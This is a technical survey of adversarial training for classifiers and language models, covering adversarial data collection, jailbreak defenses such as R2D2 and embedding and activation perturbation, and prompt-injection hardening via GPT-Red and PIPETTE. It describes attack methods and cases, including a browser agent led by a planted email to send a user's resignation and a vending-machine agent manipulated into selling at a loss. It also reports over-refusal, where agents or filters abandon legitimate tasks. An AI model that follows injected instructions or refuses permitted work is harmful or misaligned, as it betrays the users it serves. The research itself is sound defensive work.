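These datasets did not show whether writing adversarial examples is a better use of workers' time than writing ordinary ones. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this by randomly assigning workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a second model, or ordinary questions. All three groups used the same passages, and the researchers compared training sets of equal size.

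Training on adversarial questions usually helped models on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa answered 21.9% of AdversarialQA's hardest questions exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. On twelve datasets from other domains, training on ordinary questions mostly worked better, and for BERT it was significantly better on nine of them. BERT answered 35.1% of biomedical questions exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

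A random sample of the adversarial group's questions, including failed attempts, usually made better training data than the successful questions alone. Training only on the successful ones gives a model little practice at common kinds of question. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and people, so workers learned to avoid asking them. One set of successful questions had 50 beginning with "when", compared with 148 in the matching ordinary set.

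In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round of collecting adversarial examples was too few. They ran twenty rounds for language inference, using ten passages and three groups of writers. One group tried to fool a model that was retrained after each round, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third wrote examples without a model. They tested the resulting models on about 1,000 statements that researchers wrote about the same passages without trying to fool a model. Training on the third group's examples gave the best results for the first four rounds, but those results then leveled off. After twenty rounds, the model trained on the first group's examples made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the third group's. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The adversarial examples cost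 about twice as much each, but they were more varied.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, ordinary data works better after a single round. The gains that Wallace and colleagues found extend to new kinds of statement about familiar passages, but on two outside datasets all their models did about equally well. So neither study shows that adversarial writing helps in new domains. Testing that would take many rounds on a large and varied set of passages, which neither group had the resources to run.

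### A classifier that must not miss an injury

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, aimed for a model that almost never fails. A language model wrote one-sentence continuations of short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors first wrote attacks by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each lowered the classifier's injury score.

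Training the classifier on all these attacks raised the average time that contractors with the tool needed to find a failure from 13 minutes to 26. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. Performance on ordinary inputs did not suffer. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a random sample, although it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

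The failures contractors still found were milder than before, and the worst in a small sample only implied that a character's father had died. But members of the research team, using the same tool with different tactics, found failures that described injuries directly. The doubled search time therefore measures how hard the classifier was for these contractors to fool, and a more skilled attacker could do better. Most attacks on the final classifier also worked on the earlier ones, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that training had not fixed. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to fix many of them but to leave the basic situation unchanged.

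Human attackers have the same role as PGD, and their attacks also transfer between models. But their attacks have no defined set of allowed inputs, so nobody can compute a worst-case loss or certify a result. People are also slower than PGD, which makes new examples for every weight update, whereas Wallace and colleagues needed about a day per round. At 26 minutes each, people would need about 21,700 hours to write 50,000 examples, the number PGD makes in one pass through CIFAR-10. However, people can look for failures that no list of synonyms covers, such as missing a death that the text only implies.

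Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. Automated attackers have since become common in work on chat models, often alongside human attackers. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had language models generate attacks for a list of risk categories. This covered more topics, but the practitioner also kept human-written attacks because they were more nuanced.

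## Training language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any transformation of a harmful request that leads the model to fulfill the original intent. An attacker might reword the request, hide it in a story, append odd characters or build up to it over several turns.

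Indirect prompt injection targets models that read outside material while working for a user. The attacker plants an instruction in an email, web page or file, and the model follows it instead of the user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an injection that the company's automated attacker found. A user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. In a direct injection, the person chatting with the model tries to override its developer's instructions.

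Jailbreaks and prompt injections have no natural perturbation budget. For images, a budget keeps the label correct and limits the search for adversarial examples. A harmful request stays harmful however much the attacker rewrites it, so the model should refuse every version. An injected instruction has no original to compare it with. A threat model can restrict where the attacker may write, but OpenAI describes the places where an agent can encounter untrusted text as effectively unbounded.

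Jailbreaks and prompt injections also call for different responses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, whereas an agent facing an injection has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the genuine data around it.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate. Some define it as the share of attempts that succeed, and others as the share of tasks on which at least one of many attempts succeeds. The second figure can be far higher for the same model.

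### Training on searched prompts

The most direct method searches for jailbreak prompts during training, as PGD searches for image perturbations. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors and a training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 searches for these prompts with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that needs the model's weights. GCG uses gradients to choose changes to a prompt's tokens (words and word fragments) and keeps those that make a chosen harmful response more likely.

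GCG took 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with 7 billion weights. R2D2 makes 4,000 prompt updates, which would take about 1,300 processor-hours if each search started from scratch. It therefore keeps a pool of 180 prompts and continues improving them, much as "free" adversarial training reuses perturbations. At each of 500 training steps, the program does the following:

1. It draws eight prompts from the pool.
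2. It runs five GCG steps on each against the current model.
3. It updates the model's weights on the improved prompts.

The method resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the prompts varied. The whole run took 16 hours on eight processors.

For an attacked prompt x, a harmful target response t and a fixed refusal r, the loss is

−ln(1 − p(t | x)) − ln p(r | x) + the ordinary loss on harmless conversations.

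The first term makes the harmful response less likely, the second makes the refusal more likely, and the third is meant to preserve the model's general ability.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2, the next most robust models. R2D2 also improved robustness to every other attack that Mazeika and colleagues tested, but by less when the attack was unlike GCG. PAIR and TAP, two of the attacks for which robustness improved less, use another language model to rewrite the request and do not follow the target's gradients, so part of R2D2's advantage against GCG could be gradient masking.

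R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a chat model from the same family scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training preserved general performance. The two models differed in their other fine-tuning, so the half-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much adversarial training lowered the score.

### Perturbing embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux and others used PGD instead of the search over tokens. Their method, continuous adversarial training, perturbs embeddings as FreeLB and SMART did, but it searches for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful response most likely.

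Let e be the embeddings of a harmful prompt and δ the perturbation, with each token's part of δ no longer than ε in the ℓ2 norm. The loss is

α · [ln p(harmful response | e + δ) − ln p(safe response | e + δ)] − ln p(good answer | harmless prompt),

where α sets the weight on robustness. Unlike R2D2's first term, ln p(harmful response) has no lower limit. If the probability of the harmful response falls from 10^−10 to 10^−20, R2D2's term hardly changes, while this one falls by 23. Training could therefore keep reducing a probability that is already negligible and damage the model's other abilities. Implementations cut the loss off at a threshold to prevent this.

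Continuous adversarial training is fast. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 13 to 17 minutes each, compared with 16 hours for R2D2. Some of the difference is because they updated only small added matrices instead of the full network.

MixAT, by Dékány and others (2025), trains on both jailbreak prompts and perturbed embeddings. The prompts cover some attacks that small perturbations cannot represent, but finding these prompts takes extra computation.

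### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of an intermediate layer. In the targeted version by Sheshadri and others (2024), the attack searches for a change to the activations that makes a chosen harmful response most likely. Training then minimizes −ln p(refusal) with that change in place. Another version, by Yu and others (2025), needs no search. It subtracts the average activations for harmful prompts from the average for harmless ones and adds the difference to a harmful prompt's activations. The later layers then receive activations that resemble those of a harmless prompt, and the model has to learn to refuse anyway.

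Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that these attacks produce only one kind of harmful behavior at a time, usually direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce harmful role-play, code or answers in other languages. Their method learns several directions at once. It adds each one to the activations of an early layer and measures the average shift this causes in a later layer across many harmful prompts. The shifts form the columns of a matrix, and the attack maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

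Rewarding a high nuclear norm favors shifts that are large and differ in direction. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of √2, or about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones give 2. The trainer then teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts under every learned direction. On harmless prompts, a divergence penalty keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model.

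Chen and colleagues report better robustness to jailbreaks in models with 7 to 8 billion weights, without excessive refusals. They also found that the attack produced responses with more varied meanings. But the nuclear norm does not measure harm, and a large shift could make the output incoherent, so varied meanings are useful evidence only if the responses also comply with the harmful request.

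### Why embedding noise might stop token attacks

A real attacker can type only tokens, so it is not obvious why training on points between tokens should help. The argument has four premises:

- Changing tokens also changes embeddings.
- The perturbations used in training cover the changes real attackers make, or are at least as damaging.
- PGD finds perturbations close to the worst ones allowed.
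- Robustness to these perturbations carries over to prompts outside the training region.

The first premise holds by construction, but the second is false if taken literally. A perturbation of limited size moves each embedding slightly and leaves the number of tokens unchanged, whereas a jailbreak may add twenty tokens or rewrite the whole request. The convex hull used against word substitutions did not have this problem because it contained every allowed word.

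The weaker form of the second premise has more support. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) found embedding attacks considerably more powerful than token attacks. But training on a strong attack does not always protect against a weaker one of a different kind, as results for rotated and warped images showed. The third premise is not guaranteed either, because PGD can stop at a local maximum here too.

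Fu and Wang address the fourth premise with a simplified model. Their "prompt" is a list of N solved regression examples followed by a question, and a one-layer linear transformer predicts the answer. An embedding matrix first transforms each input. Training perturbs the embeddings of all N examples by up to ε, while the attacker at test time changes the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each. Up to constant factors, they prove that the robust risk is at most

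(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (Σ σᵢ⁴)/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls as ε grows, so perturbing embeddings in training gives a better guarantee against changes to the raw inputs.

The benefit depends heavily on how large ε is relative to the singular values. If σ_min is 1 and the matrix stays fixed, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, but raising it to 0.05, the value Fu and Wang used on real models, lowers the term by less than a thousandth of a percent. The theorem therefore explains the success of such small perturbations only if some singular values are also very small.

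Their formula for the trained model's prediction shows two further problems. With a fixed embedding matrix, a large ε shrinks every prediction toward zero. A model that always outputs zero is impossible to manipulate but useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything. The formula also depends only on the size of ε relative to the embeddings, so training could cancel out a larger ε by enlarging the embeddings.

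The proof also assumes Gaussian data, a particular starting point and training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss. Showing that larger perturbations reduce risk would require a lower bound on risk, since an upper bound can fall while the risk stays the same.

The experiments give stronger support than the theorem. Fu and Wang tested six models on 100 harmful requests, with five tries per jailbreak prompt. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of an older OpenAI model.

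| Model | GCG success, before | After | PAIR success, before | After | Answers preferred, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 64.4% | 7.8% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 13.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 41.8% | 5.0% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
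| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

The protection extended to PAIR, an attack that rewrites the whole prompt, so the fourth premise holds to a useful degree. However, every model got worse at answering ordinary prompts. Mistral got so much worse that some of its apparent robustness may come from general damage to the model.

Fu and Wang also used the theorem to design a penalty that makes the embedding matrix's singular values more equal. With the new method, the judge preferred 65.1% of Vicuna's answers, up from 36.7%, though Vicuna became slightly less robust. For Llama 3.1, the share fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. These changes can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the new method also lowered the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Changing the penalty's strength had no consistent effect, which is weak evidence against applying the theorem to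 real models.

### Reinforcement learning against a trained attacker

Another approach trains a language model to write the attacks. The attacker earns a reward when an attack succeeds, so it can learn strategies that no gradient search over tokens would find. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores several attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attacks succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all fail, the attacker learns nothing, so it needs an opponent that it beats only some of the time.

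Researchers can train the attacker and the defender at the same time. Earlier researchers had found GRPO unstable in this setting. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of GRPO for training both.

The largest published example is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI used to harden GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started it from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Each round of this self-play has five steps:

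1. The program picks a task, a defending model and a place where the attacker may write, such as one search result. It also sets a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft.
3. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to attacks that break the rules.
4. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues with its task.
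5. Both models receive rewards and update their weights.

For indirect injections, GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. If the defender ignores the attack but abandons the task, neither earns a reward, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. GPT-Red tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

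In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many models with different weaknesses. They then took attacks found against one of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe each opponent.

GPT-5.6 trained on injections that the finished GPT-Red had written, and was not one of these opponents. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped to train previous GPT models.

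### The GPT-Red results

In the OpenAI company post *GPT‑Red* (2026), Wallace and colleagues compare the attacker GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public competition. GPT-Red found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Part of this lead comes from GPT-Red's ability to query the target and revise its attacks. GPT-5.5, without attack training, roughly matched people when it had to write a single attack and did much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may invent scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

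GPT-Red's attacks also worked on a real-world agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut a price to $0.50, order a new item and sell it at a loss, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI tested, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This rate is per attempt, so it isn't comparable to the 84%, which is a share of scenarios. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

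GPT-5.6 did less well on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's injections and held back the stronger half for testing, along with several datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out group. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks account for some of the failures. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, under 4% succeeded.

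These figures show that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red far better than its predecessors did, but not how well it would resist a different attacker. GPT-Red could revise its text in response to GPT-5.6, but its weights had never been trained against that model. In the Go experiments, a separately trained adversary exposed weaknesses that remained after nine rounds of adversarial training. The equivalent test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6, preferably starting from another company's model, since GPT-Red and its targets may share blind spots.

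GPT-Red also works within a fixed threat model. It is allowed to edit one tool response or a few unprotected files, and it has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that made agents copy the injected text into their own emails and files. These occurred only in simulations, and OpenAI plans to train future models against them. The discovery shows that automated searching is useful, but also that a low failure rate on known goals is weak evidence about goals nobody has tested.

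### A larger collection and a weaker defense

An attacker that succeeds more often does not necessarily provide better training data. A study by He and colleagues compared two attackers trained with reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and the one introduced in *PISmith* (2026). They trained agents on each attacker's successful injections, then tested the agents on 40 unfamiliar tasks against three new attacks, two of which could make about 250 attempts per task.

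The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model that completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before training. "Hijacked" is the share of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked. In imitation training, the agent copies the actions it would have taken without the injection.

| Source of attacks | Attacks collected | Hijacked, reinforcement learning | Ordinary tasks completed | Hijacked, imitation | Ordinary tasks completed |
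|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 54.6% | 15.0% | 49.5% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 60.8% | 12.5% | 53.6% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 59.8% | 2.5% | 58.8% |

With reinforcement learning, PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defense, with 19 of 40 tasks hijacked instead of 11. With imitation, it gave the stronger defense, and on a Llama model it did worse by only one or two tasks. The evidence that a larger collection can be worse therefore comes mainly from one comparison, but none of the four comparisons shows that many more successful attacks reliably give a much better defense.

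He and colleagues attribute this to repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, it can collect rewards by rewording the trick. Both older attackers have safeguards against repetition, but these measure differences in wording. PIPETTE instead uses a language model to describe how each injection redirects the agent, then breaks the descriptions down into a dictionary of strategies. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the known strategies explain a new attack. Only successful attacks earn a bonus, equal to one minus this score, so a reworded trick scoring 0.9 earns 0.1 and a new one scoring 0.2 earns 0.8.

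Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four comparisons. But its collection was also the largest, so the table does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. Training on equally large random samples from each collection would separate them.

The full method also changes the defender's training. It teaches the agent to check whether outside material contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores individual tokens by comparing their probability when the agent has been told to ignore the injection with their probability when it has been told to follow it. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the token's reward is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.1, before centering and clipping. Scoring tokens this way shows which part of a long response went wrong, which a single reward for the whole task does not.

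After training with the full PIPETTE method, the two attacks that adapted to the agent hijacked three models on 0% to 10% of tasks. The highest rate was on GPT-OSS-20B, where hijackings fell from 37 of 40 tasks before training to 4. Both attacks used small language models and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker who knew the defense could probably succeed more often.

### Over-refusal and lost capability

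A model that refuses every request has a jailbreak success rate of zero, so that rate alone can't detect over-refusal, which means rejecting harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Tests for over-refusal use prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful. The equivalent failure for agents is abandoning a task whenever a document contains something that looks like an instruction.

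Filtering out prompt injections can also keep an agent from completing its tasks. On Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, which screens the material an agent reads. One attack succeeded only 0.24% of the time, but the agent completed just 16.2% of users' tasks while under attack, because the filter discarded useful data along with the injection. With PIPETTE, the attack succeeded 1.43% of the time, and the agent completed 58.1% of the tasks.

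Adversarial training can have the same effect less visibly. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the Llama model's completion of ordinary tasks from 40.2% to 15.5%. He et al. suggest that imitation shows the agent correct actions but gives no feedback when it departs from them. With PIPETTE's full method, the same model completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, the method reduced completion of user tasks under one adaptive attack from 97.5% to 87.5%.

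OpenAI reports that training against GPT-Red did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default. This is plausible for prompt injection, because the defender gets no reward if it abandons its task. The reward in jailbreak training lacks this safeguard, because refusing always minimizes the harm score, so training has to include enough harmless requests to keep the model from refusing by default.

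### Model size and attack computation

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between model size and jailbreak success within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although differences between families were large. An earlier study had found larger models harder to attack. Mazeika and colleagues tested models with ordinary safety training, so their result does not show whether larger models gain more from adversarial training.

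Larger agents may be easier to hijack. Before the new training, the stronger adaptive attack in He and colleagues' tests succeeded on 17.5% of tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 70% with Qwen3.6-27B. One possible reason is that an agent must be capable enough to carry out the attacker's task, and the Llama model often failed at ordinary ones. But capability cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B was hijacked on 92.5% of tasks despite completing only about half of its ordinary ones.

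More computation helps attackers. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a defender. The attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each response than when it made independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

More computation also helps defenders who use it to create better training attacks. In a smaller experiment by the same group, defenders became more robust when the attacker trained alongside them than when it was fixed, whether or not the fixed attacker could query the defender. Successive GPT releases became steadily harder for GPT-Red to attack, but they differed in much more than their adversarial training. Measuring how robustness scales would require training the same model with increasing amounts of attack computation, then testing each version with a new attacker whose computation also increases.
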